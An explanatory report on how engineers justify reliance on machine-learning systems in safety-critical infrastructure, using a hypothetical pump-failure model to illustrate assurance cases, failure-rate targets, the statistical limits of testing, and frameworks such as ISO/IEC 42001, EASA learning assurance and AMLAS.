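# AI assurance in safety-critical sectors and the limits of explainability

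## What does assurance mean for AI in safety-critical sectors?

AI assurance means using argument and evidence to justify the belief that an AI system is safe enough for the job it does. Engineers have long had to assure aircraft controls, railway signalling and reactor shutdown systems before anyone may rely on them. They now have to do the same for machine learning software, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

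The demand for assurance is strongest in critical infrastructure, the systems that essential services depend on. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency counts 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to *The Black Box Problem* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They include energy, water, transport, health care, communications and nuclear power. All of them need electricity, so a failure in the energy sector can spread to the rest.

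A hypothetical power plant has two cooling-water pumps, one running and one on standby. A neural network (a machine-learning model built from layers of simple numerical units) monitors the running pump's bearing temperature and vibration, and warns the control room when it predicts that a bearing will fail. Staff decide whether to switch to the standby pump and send someone to inspect the bearing. The plant bought the model from a supplier, who trained it on records from many pumps. An electrical trip with no AI still stops the pump if the bearing gets too hot. What would entitle the plant's managers to rely on the warnings?

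### Assurance, testing, certification, governance and trust

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will avoid certain harmful behaviours, or will show them no more often than a stated rate, such as once in a million demands. Assurance is the process of justifying that claim, so that believing it is rational and later experience will very probably confirm it.

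A supplier might make a pump model more accurate than last year's version. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome such improvements, but they don't count them as assurance until someone can justify a limit on how often the model fails. Risk is usually defined as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. A seized bearing does the same damage whether or not anyone predicted it, so if the severity stays fixed, the plant has to limit how often bearings seize.

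Testing supplies evidence for a claim like this. An engineer who runs the pump model on 50 recorded failures learns how it did on those 50. Whether the result carries over to this plant, with its own sensors and its own make of pump, is a further question, and answering it takes an argument. (For the failure rates that aviation requires, no feasible amount of testing would be enough by itself.)

Certification is narrower than assurance. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body, defines it as an independent body's statement that a product, service or organisation has been tested against objective standards and met them. A certificate can serve as evidence, but only for what the standard covers. For example, the plant's operators learn little about missed bearing failures from a certificate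 that the supplier runs its software projects in an orderly way.

AI governance covers all the means by which governments, developers and buyers shape and control AI, including regulation, standards and statements of principle. These set the criteria, and assurance provides reliable information about whether they are being met.

Trust is an attitude that people can hold for bad reasons. CDEI distinguishes it from trustworthiness, which is whether a system deserves to be trusted. Operators may misplace their trust in a poor pump model, or ignore a good one and lose its benefit. CDEI argues that to align trust with trustworthiness, an organisation has to find out whether the system is trustworthy and then give the evidence to the people who depend on it, in a form they can use.

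CDEI took its concept of assurance from accounting, where an independent practitioner examines a subject against agreed criteria and reports a conclusion to someone who relies on it. The UK government still uses this broad sense, describing assurance as tools and techniques to "measure, evaluate, and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". A bias audit or an impact assessment counts as assurance under that description, even if it places no bound on failures. A vendor could therefore truthfully sell "AI assurance" containing nothing that a nuclear safety engineer would recognise as assurance. Sectors where failures injure people need the engineers' stricter meaning.

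### From hazards to verification

A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. Engineers begin with hazards because they can't say what a system must do until they know what could go wrong. One established method, HAZOP, takes each output of a system and asks what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. Applied to the pump model, the questions are easy to answer:

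- If a warning is absent, the bearing seizes at full power with nobody prepared.
- If it is late, staff start the standby pump in a hurry, and may make mistakes.
- If it is wrong, staff shut down a healthy pump. If it is wrong often, they stop paying attention.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI may require new guidewords, such as "is a lie" or "is biased". They also warn that many of the worst accidents came from parts that each worked as intended but interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. For example, if the maintenance crew fits a better vibration sensor that reports in different units, the warnings could stop even though the sensor and the model both work.

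When engineers find hazards, they change the design to remove or reduce them, then check the changes for new hazards, such as a standby pump that may fail to start. After some rounds of this, they can write requirements. A requirement describes an effect on the world outside the computer, not the method of achieving it. One for the main pump might be that the control room receives a warning at least 24 hours before a bearing failure. This requirement holds only under assumptions about the surroundings, such as that the sensors are calibrated and that the supplier had data on that type of pump. Engineers call the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that identifying these assumptions is often the most difficult and error-prone part of the work.

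Somebody then has to show that meeting the requirements would in fact keep the plant safe. Bloomfield and Rushby call this validation, and it always involves judgement. After it the developers write a specification, which sets out how the system will behave in order to meet the requirements, and they build the system. Three checks remain, which Bloomfield and Rushby call verification:

- Intent: a system that follows the specification would meet the requirements. If the software raises an alarm whenever the model's score stays above a threshold for ten minutes, would that really give 24 hours' notice?
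- Correctness: the finished system follows the specification.
- Innocuity: anything in the system that no requirement asked for does no unacceptable harm. The supplier's package may include a remote-update function, and the plant has to know that nobody can reach the pump controls through it.

### The assurance case

At each of these steps, somebody must show that a property holds. An assurance case is the organised reasoning used to show this, and engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from a UK defence standard, under which a safety case must show that a system is safe enough for one particular use in one particular setting. A supplier therefore can't write a single safety case for a pump model and attach it to every sale.

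*Argument-based assurance cases*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, uses AI examples to explain the standard terms for the parts of an assurance case. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings. Evidence is the recorded material that bears on the claim, such as test results, measurements and design records. The argument is the reasoning that connects them, and people leave it out more often than the other parts. Without it, someone reading a set of test reports has to guess why those tests, on that data, support the claim. In practice, claims form a hierarchy in which a top claim rests on subclaims, and each subclaim rests on further subclaims or directly on evidence.

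A small assurance case for the pump model could make the top claim that, within its stated operating conditions, the system gives the control room at least 24 hours' notice of a bearing failure and misses no more than one failure in a hundred. The figures are invented. Three subclaims would support the top claim.

| Subclaim | Why the top claim needs it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The plant has defined "bearing failure" and the operating conditions correctly. | Otherwise the model could meet its target and still miss failures that matter here. | Hazard analysis; maintenance history of this pump; the supplier's list of pump types and sensors in the training data |
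| Within those conditions, the model detects at least 99 failures in 100, a day or more ahead. | This is the performance itself. | Tests on recorded failures that the supplier kept out of training; a comparison of those records with the plant's own data |
| In service, the conditions continue to hold and every warning reaches the control room. | A good test result says nothing about a drifting sensor or a dead network link. | Calibration records; an automatic check for readings outside the training range; alarm drills; a log of warnings and outcomes |

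Even this modest case requires a lot of evidence. To support the second subclaim with 95% confidence by testing alone, the supplier would need to test the model on about 300 recorded failures without a miss, since a model that misses exactly one in a hundred would still pass 299 tests in a row about 5% of the time ($0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$). A critic could also defeat the result without disputing any of the tests, by pointing out that the 300 failures came from a different make of pump. Bloomfield and Rushby want assurance cases to face this kind of hostile examination before anyone relies on them.

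The case is also only a fragment. In a safety case for the whole plant, the claim about warnings would support a claim about loss of cooling water, along with claims about the standby pump and the electrical trip. The false alarms from the hazard list would need a separate claim.

Safety cases grew out of accidents. Habli and colleagues trace them to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988. High-rise housing is the latest sector to adopt them, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Each time, regulators moved from prescribing how to build things towards setting a goal and requiring the operator to argue that it had been met. They reasoned that operators know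 their own systems best and that detailed rules lag behind the technology.

Safety cases have a mixed record. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan showed how a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues, who advocate safety cases, also concede that industries adopted them largely because they look sensible, and that critics have found no robust evidence of how well they work as a form of regulation. This lack of evidence also weakens proposals to use safety cases for AI.

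### Where operators use AI in 2025 and 2026

Most AI in infrastructure gives advice. Its use is best documented in the electricity sector, thanks to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (transmission and distribution), an Idaho National Laboratory survey by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025). Utilities use AI to detect faults and intrusions, forecast demand and equipment failure, and answer customers. California's grid operator is piloting an assistant that reads outage reports, matches them with system data and summarises the likely effect on the grid for staff who used to sift the reports by hand. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has a similar role in mind for AI, and its engineers' *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes decision support that gives operators real-time recommendations.

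Direct control is rarer. Stewart and colleagues report that utilities are still cautious about fully autonomous grid operation, but the researchers did find cases of closed-loop control. Entergy Louisiana, for example, has a system that uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failure and reroutes power automatically. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages, a figure Stewart and colleagues took from the trade press.

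The evidence for water, transport and health is thinner and comes mostly from *The Black Box Problem*. Water companies use AI to monitor quality, find leaks and forecast demand. Hospitals use it to support diagnosis and to predict which patients are at risk. Transport has gone furthest in giving AI control, because self-driving cars steer and brake by themselves. It has also had the most visible failures. Habli and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 and the suspension of Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco in 2023.

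Nuclear operators have been the most careful. The Californian utility PG&E began with a search tool for the US regulator's documents, according to the American Nuclear Society's news service (ANS, 2026). The World Association of Nuclear Operators has AI tools to help it monitor plant performance and predict trends (Dalton, 2026, *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends*). *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece from Fierce Network, makes the stronger claim that four US reactors already have AI in "live operational environments". The claim is hard to interpret because that phrase could cover anything from document search to control.

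The distinction between advice and control depends partly on whether staff have time to check the advice. *The Black Box Problem* gives the example of a reactor operator who receives a recommendation based on sensor readings and has no time to check it. If staff must act within a minute and checking takes ten, the system is effectively in control. The pump model gives a day's notice, so staff have time to check its output.

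Assurance is also harder when an operator buys its AI, because the operator has to justify the safety of the plant while the supplier holds the training data, the design records and most of the test results. Stewart and colleagues found that large utilities can afford to develop and test their own tools, while small ones tend to buy them and often lack the bargaining power to get a product changed. In Britain, most infrastructure operators buy rather than build, according to the trade body techUK's December 2026 notice for *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*. Some AI comes built into equipment. The meter maker Itron, for example, is adding AI processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. Suppliers also switch on AI in products that a customer already has, sometimes without telling the customer, according to participants at a workshop that informed techUK's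 *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline*.

### Trustworthy and explainable AI

Policy documents usually state the goal as trustworthy AI, meaning AI that is safe, robust, fair, secure, accountable and explainable. These properties need quite different evidence, and a system can have some without the others.

Explainability is the degree to which people can be given reasons for a model's outputs that they can understand and use. One broad approach is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its computation directly. Examples include a small decision tree and a rule that raises an alarm when the bearing is above 90°C and vibration has risen for an hour. The other is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of an output after the model has been trained. Such a method might report that the rise in vibration contributed most to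 this morning's warning from the pump network. The engineer then has to assess both the warning and the explanation, since either could be wrong.

Regulators and operators want AI whose behaviour they can both explain and justify, but both are difficult with the models most in demand. ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought together regulators, operators and technologists, who drew up a mock safety case for a use close to the pump example, detecting anomalies in live plant data. According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the participants wanted such systems to "show their working" in a form that an auditor can check, and they concluded that explainability alone would not be enough where the safety stakes are high. But a deep neural network can have millions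 or billions of parameters, and nobody can trace one warning back through them to a reason. Justification is no easier, because the developers arrived at the network's behaviour by training and trial, which leaves an assessor with no design to check against a specification. Nobody could have written that specification either, because no engineer can list in advance every pattern that a failing bearing will produce, which is why the plant wanted a learned model.

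## Why are testing and design review not enough for machine learning?

### How rarely critical systems may fail

The less often a system may fail, the stronger the justification for it must be. Under US aviation rules, a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that it is not expected even once in the operating life of all aeroplanes of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that the aeroplanes of a modern type make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, so together they may spend around a billion hours in the air. They conclude that the failure rate must be no higher than about one per billion hours, or $10^{-9}$ per hour.

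That requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that equipment that only just meets it has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also carries many such pieces of equipment. The nuclear figures in the table below come from their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), and the others come from the 1993 paper. A "demand" is an occasion when a plant needs its protection system to act.

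| System | Required limit |
|---|---|
| Critical equipment on an airliner | $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour |
| Safety processor for urban trains | $10^{-12}$ failures per hour |
| Key computer system for US air traffic control | Out of service for 3 seconds a year |
| Reactor protection system at Sizewell B | $10^{-7}$ failures per demand |
| Reactor protection system for the proposed UK EPR | $10^{-9}$ failures per demand |

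Self-driving cars may face a similar target. Road accidents kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, a little over ten for every billion miles driven. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept driverless cars that were only ten times safer, and they quote a former head of Volkswagen who thought the same. At an average of 30 mph, a car 100 times safer than today's would have a fatal accident about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ times per hour, close to the figure for airliners.

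### The limit of testing

Suppose that a system has run for $n$ hours without failing and that nobody knows anything else about it. If it fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, its chance of surviving $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Someone with no idea of $\lambda$ might treat every value as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The chance of $m$ more hours without failure is then

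$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda (n+m)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda n}\,d\lambda} = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

So after $n$ hours without failure, the chance of another $n$ is 50%. A 50% chance of getting through a billion hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. Running 1,000 copies day and night would still take more than a century, and raising the odds to 95% would take nineteen times as long. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics and software, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the standard acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

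Fast computers can shorten the wait by running software in simulation. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini counted this as progress, but they warned that it raises doubts about whether the test equipment reproduces real conditions and whether the test oracle, the program that marks each test as a pass or a fail, is always right. They also said that the lowest failure rate a developer can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing the developer can do, rejecting a common reading of their earlier work that nobody can ever demonstrate anything better than $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ failures per demand.

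Developers can't reach these levels by debugging either. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure would give confidence that it hasn't.

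### What design analysis adds

The calculation above assumed that nobody knows anything about the system except its test record. Aviation engineers know much more, because they examine the requirements, the specification and the code, and trace each one to the next. DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance on software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical of its four main levels.

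By that stage the assessors don't expect to find faults, and would doubt the whole development process if they did. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that the scrutiny serves to justify a probability that the software has no faults. They count only faults that could cause a failure of the severity being assessed, so a misspelled label on a display wouldn't matter. Software without such faults never fails in that way, so if this probability is $P$, the chance of no such failure over any period of service, however long, is at least $P$.

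*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives the example of an operator who wants to be 90% sure that a system will get through 10,000 demands without an accident. The developer could show either that the system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, or that there is a 90% probability that it has no dangerous faults. The second claim still leaves a 10% chance that the software has such faults, in which case it might fail on one demand in a hundred, and few regulators would accept that. A modest amount of testing can make a fault that causes such frequent failures very unlikely.

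Conservative Bayesian inference combines the two kinds of evidence. Suppose that software with a fault has a probability $q$ of failing in any one hour. It survives a test of $n$ hours with probability $x = (1-q)^n$, and it survives the test plus $m$ hours of service with probability $x^{1+m/n}$. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that software which has passed the test will survive those $m$ further hours:

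$$\frac{P + (1-P)\,x^{1+m/n}}{P + (1-P)\,x}$$

Nobody knows $q$, so the assessor uses the value of $x$ between 0 and 1 that makes the result smallest. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that no other assumption about how often faulty software fails would give a lower result. They counted demands instead of hours, but described the change to hours as straightforward. An assessor therefore has to defend only $P$ and the test record. The next table shows how much $P$ affects the result.

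| Belief before the test | Chance of surviving as long again ($m=n$) | Chance of surviving ten times as long ($m=10n$) |
|---|---|---|
| None (uniform prior) | 50% | 9% |
| 50% probability of no faults | At least 83% | At least 60% |
| 95% probability of no faults | At least 99% | At least 96% |

The worst case is a fault of moderate frequency, because the test would almost certainly have revealed a frequent fault, and a very rare one would be unlikely to cause a failure in service. With $P = 0.95$ and $m = 10n$, the most damaging fault has a 78% chance of escaping the test and then a 91% chance of causing a failure in service.

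A uniform prior can mislead an assessor into becoming far more confident than the worst case allows. This prior treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely if the software has faults, and a short run of successes practically rules out most of those values. The prior looks pessimistic only because it implies that faulty software would fail on half of its demands on average. Strigini and Povyakalo don't expect experts to supply a better one. An expert in critical software sees few systems and may never learn their true failure rates, whereas weather forecasters learn to judge probabilities because they find out the next day whether they were right.

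Ten times the test period is still far short of an airliner's billion hours. Engineers close the gap in stages, which they call bootstrapping. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that a new aircraft type needs assurance for only about 100,000 hours in its first year, because few are flying. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing can provide that assurance. The first year's experience then supports a prediction for a larger fleet in the second year, and so on. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, has criticised bootstrapping that starts from tests and experience alone, though he accepts it where there is justified prior confidence. He also notes that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but argue that the risk is tolerable from the start and that estimates of it fall with each safe year.

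The weak point is $P$. Rushby and colleagues present their account as the first scientific explanation of how aviation certification works, and they proposed experiments to find what values of $P$ certifiers could defend. Strigini and Povyakalo admit that evidence about how well development methods prevent faults isn't widely available. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that users of IEC 61508 still couldn't agree on what reliability its recommended practices deliver. The best evidence in favour is aviation's record. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft accident has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The software-related accidents came from wrong or missing requirements, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

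### Why machine learning lacks this prior confidence

If $P$ is zero, the formula guarantees nothing, however long the test, and an assessor has little reason to choose any other value for a neural network. The fullest account of why is *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). It identifies several things that engineers take for granted in conventional software but can't have in a trained model.

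One is a complete specification. Without one, "no faults" has no clear meaning, and nobody can write one for a task like the pump model's. Instead, as Adelard points out, developers state a broad requirement and collect examples, and the training data become the real specification. The data can differ from the requirement without anyone noticing. For example, the pump supplier may have labelled a record as a bearing failure only when the pump seized, and treated a pump that staff stopped in time as healthy. The network would then learn to ignore some of the signs the plant wants it to detect, and every test that used the same labels would count this as correct.

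Conventional assurance also relies on a traceable link from design intent to behaviour. In a conventional alarm program, a reviewer can find the line that compares the bearing temperature with 90°C and the requirement it implements. At each review, engineers can find faults introduced in earlier steps. A trained network contains no such line. Adelard accepts that the network's failures are systematic in principle, since the same input gives the same wrong output each time. But nobody can describe in advance which inputs will cause failures, so engineers have to treat them as if they were random.

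Neural networks are also harder to repair than conventional software, where a programmer who corrects one function can retest it and check that the rest still works. To correct a network, developers change the data or the learning algorithm and usually train it again, which can alter its output for any input. Adelard concludes that they must repeat all the tests. Retraining also undermines bootstrapping, because the years of safe service were recorded with the old network. Strictly, the retrained network needs a new estimate of $P$.

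Test results also provide little evidence about cases between those tested. If a steel beam holds at 10 tonnes and at 12, an engineer can be confident that it will hold at 11. But a network that gives the right warning at two vibration levels could give the wrong one at a level between them. An earlier Adelard study, ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), illustrates this with a classifier that passes every test while two defects lie undetected between the test cases. Littlewood and Strigini made the same complaint about ordinary software in 1993, but reviewers of ordinary software can read the code to learn what happens between the tests.

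The effect on regulation is clearest in the UK nuclear industry, where the case for a computer-based safety system must have two parts. The first, production excellence, is a demonstration that the developer followed good practice at every stage, from specification to commissioning. In the second, independent confidence-building measures, separate assessors examine and test the finished product. Either part may make up for a weakness in the other.

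Neural networks weaken the assurance that comes from both good development practice and independent assessment. There is little settled good practice for AI development, which is often experimental and varies with the data, the algorithm and the resources available. Even following an agreed standard would help less, because good practice is meant to prevent faults and catch those that still occur, and neither works well without a link between what developers intend and how the network behaves. Independent assessors can analyse the program that runs the network and show that it won't crash, but to check the network's judgements they can often do little except supply inputs and look at the outputs.

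Bloomfield and Rushby think that random tests, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, give very little confidence on their own. In their view, critical systems need different methods rather than more of the same testing. They favour runtime monitors, separate components that check the model's outputs during operation. Other researchers hope to prove properties of the network mathematically.

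A developer could try to keep using the calculation by making a weaker claim than freedom from faults. According to Strigini and Povyakalo, if an organisation's earlier products ran for years without failing, that record can justify some probability that the next product's failure rate is very close to zero, and the worst-case method still works. ONR's 2021 study suggested a similar form of conservative Bayesian inference for AI, starting from a stated confidence that the failure rate is below some limit. This approach seems the most promising, but the developer would need a record of comparable models, built in a comparable way, that had almost never failed. Such a record is difficult to build when methods change between projects.

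Most AI models also fail sometimes in testing, so they cannot be free of faults. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the method to systems with some observed failures. The method can still give useful predictions for a limited period, but the guaranteed chance of operating without failure shrinks towards zero as the period gets longer. For a system with no observed failures, that chance never drops below the probability that the system has no faults.

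### Where testing can be enough

Many uses of AI in infrastructure don't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as $10^{-9}$. Bloomfield and Rushby associate weak assurance with a failure rate of about $10^{-3}$, though they call such figures speculative because the right value depends on the harm and on how many systems are in use. The pump model is backed up by an independent electrical trip, so missing one bearing failure in a thousand might be more than good enough. The supplier needs about 3,000 tests without a miss to claim that rate with 95% confidence, and nobody has to understand how the network works.

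The tests must meet strict conditions, however. Bloomfield and Rushby require a random sample of the situations the system will face in service, in the proportions in which they will occur. The test equipment must reproduce the real environment, and the oracle must be correct. Engineers also need grounds to believe the future will resemble the past, so they have to consider worn sensors, software updates and attackers.

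About 4,700 tests with one miss support the same claim as 3,000 with none. But if the pump supplier retrains the network to correct the miss, the count starts again from zero. The supplier may also struggle to find 3,000 recorded failures of the right type of bearing. A claim about false alarms would be easier to support, because pumps run normally for thousands of hours for every hour in which they are failing.

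Ordinary AI benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems on which developers compare their models, don't meet these conditions. Their compilers choose problems that are available, interesting or hard, and seldom draw them at random from the work of a particular plant. A score of 99.9% therefore doesn't establish a failure rate of $10^{-3}$ in service. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers had no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Developers also adjust their models after seeing test results, and Adelard warns that this can fit a model to the test cases.

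A benchmark can contain far fewer independent tests than it appears to. MOT16, a set of videos for testing software that tracks pedestrians, has 182,326 marked objects in its test frames, but these are repeated appearances of only 759 tracked objects. One of the better tracking programs of the time, examined in ONR's 2021 study, missed about 24% of the marked objects and lost 22% of the tracked objects for most of their time on screen. The similar figures suggest that the program missed the same people in frame after frame. An assessor who treated every appearance as an independent test would be much too confident in the results.

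Correlation of this kind also shows why prior knowledge matters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a cautious assessor who suspects that the tests may not be independent. If the assessor thinks the software might be free of faults, more successes can't reduce confidence that it meets a failure limit. If the assessor rules that out, a very long run of successes eventually reduces that confidence, because it suggests that the tests are all repeating one another.

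### Why explainability looks attractive

Above about $10^{-3}$, the plant can perhaps rely on tests, but more demanding uses need some of the understanding that reviewers get from reading conventional code. Explainability is meant to supply it. If an explanation showed the pump network responding to vibration at the frequency that a cracked bearing produces, an engineer could check this against the physics of bearings and would have a reason to expect good warnings in cases that nobody had tested. If it showed the network responding to the sensor's serial number, the engineer could reject the network at once.

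This is also a regulatory requirement. ONR requires the operators of nuclear sites to understand what their safety systems can and cannot do, and what happens if those systems fail. Its 2021 study distinguishes between understanding why an AI system took a particular action and understanding what it will do with a given input. Explainable AI mainly aims to provide the first, but confidence in a system before it enters service depends on having the second for every input it could receive. An engineer who knows exactly why a network raised one alarm may still be unable to predict how it will respond to new readings. The study concluded that neither kind of understanding was feasible at the time for most commercial AI products.

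## How do the existing assurance frameworks for AI work?

An assurance framework is a published method, standard or set of guidelines for producing or judging the evidence that an AI system is fit for its use. Frameworks differ most in what the assessor examines, so a supplier could do well on one and badly on another. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cover the organisation that builds or runs the AI. Guidance on "learning assurance" from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers the process of developing a model. AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for producing a safety case for a model in the setting where it will be used.

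| What the assessor examines | What goes in | What comes out | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation (ISO/IEC 42001, NIST) | Policies, responsibilities, risk and impact assessments | A certificate (ISO/IEC 42001) or a record of risks and decisions (NIST) | The organisation manages its AI in an orderly way |
| The development process (EASA) | Requirements, data, training and test records | Evidence that the developer looked for errors at each step and corrected them | The developer worked with discipline, and the model met its requirements on independent test data |
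| The product in its context (AMLAS) | The plant's safety requirements and a description of the model's surroundings | A safety case | There is a reasoned case that this model meets this plant's requirements, under stated assumptions |

### Managing the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023. An organisation that follows it writes an AI policy, gives named people responsibility for it, and assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. It chooses controls from a list in the standard's annex and explains why it leaves any out. It then audits itself and corrects any problems it finds. An outside body can also audit the organisation and issue a certificate.

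NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and added a companion for generative AI in 2024. The framework is voluntary and leads to no certificate. NIST divides the work into four functions: govern (set policy and responsibilities), map (establish what the system is for and what could go wrong), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them).

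Critics usually say that these frameworks assess process and not the model's behaviour. Neither sets a limit on how many bearing failures a model may miss. A supplier could assess the risk of missed failures, decide to accept one in ten, record the decision properly and keep its certificate. Defenders reply that management standards were never meant to replace engineering work, and that a model's good behaviour doesn't last if nobody in the organisation is responsible for noticing when it changes. This is fair, but it limits what the plant can do with a certificate. The certificate would give some support to the subclaim that the model will keep working in service, because somebody at the supplier should be handling faults and updates, but almost none to the subclaim that it detects 99 failures in 100.

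The consultancy Synoptix makes a different complaint in techUK's *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*, which names both frameworks. Risk-based methods are good at identifying risks, but they don't show a team when it has identified enough. A safety case helps a little, since the team can ask whether the evidence supports a particular claim, but someone still has to argue that the list of hazards is complete.

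### Aviation's learning assurance

For trained models, EASA's learning assurance is meant to replace the chain that links requirements to code in conventional aviation software. The developer has to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in the data and the training, and that the model performs well enough on inputs it hasn't seen.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA's version is a W, with a second descent and climb in the middle for the learning process. The developer sets requirements for the data, collects and checks it, then trains and verifies the model. The developer then converts the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again, since conversion can change its outputs. Finally, someone independently checks the data and the learning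 process.

According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), EASA's first usable guidance covered only Level 1 applications, in which AI assists a human. A second edition in March 2024 extended it to Level 2, in which people and AI work as a team. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on turning the guidance into formal specifications. Other bodies also assess machine-learning processes, including France's national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, which certifies them.

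Learning assurance is more informative about a model than a management certificate is, because its evidence concerns that specific model and its data. But it has no track record like the one that gives people in aviation strong prior confidence in conventional software.

### Combining the use with the technology

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, as the pump's electrical trip must. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, addresses AI in such systems by asking two questions. How is the AI used, and how well can engineers assure that kind of technology? The report answers the first with usage levels, which look like this for the pump:

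| Usage level | Pump example |
|---|---|
| A: the AI is part of the safety system | A network decides when to trip the pump (A1), or only checks the trip's sensors for faults (A2) |
| B: engineers use the AI only to develop the safety system | A network helps to write the trip's software |
| C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The bearing model changes how often the trip has to act |
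| D: the AI is outside the safety function and isolated from it | A model forecasts demand for spare parts |

The second answer is a technology class. In Class I, existing functional-safety standards are enough, as they might be for a small decision tree that an engineer can review branch by branch. Class II also requires extra methods, which engineers can identify. In Class III, nobody can yet identify methods that would be enough. A deep network could belong to Class II or III, depending on the task and on what evidence engineers would accept.

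The combination of class and level determines what the developer has to do. A Class I model at level A can go through the ordinary process for safety software. A Class III model at level A has no accepted route to approval, while the same model at level D needs no special treatment. A designer who can't improve the technology can therefore change how the plant uses it. The pump's designers did this when they left a conventional circuit in control of tripping the pump.

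The report sets no requirements, so nobody can claim to comply with it. ISO and IEC have been drafting a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to set them. Carmakers have had ISO/PAS 8800 since December 2024. It is used alongside two older standards: ISO 26262, which covers electronic and software faults, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. Developers derive an AI component's requirements from its role in the vehicle, then have to argue that their evidence suits the technology the component uses. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, has a guide, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, for engineers who already work under standards such as IEC 61508.

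### The pump model in AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the AMLAS method, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed account of the method, with a worked example of a car's camera system that has to recognise stop signs.

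The method has six stages. At each one, the developers gather evidence and use it to fill the blanks in a ready-made argument pattern. Together, the completed patterns form the safety case. Developers are meant to do this while they build the model, and to return to an earlier stage when they find a problem later.

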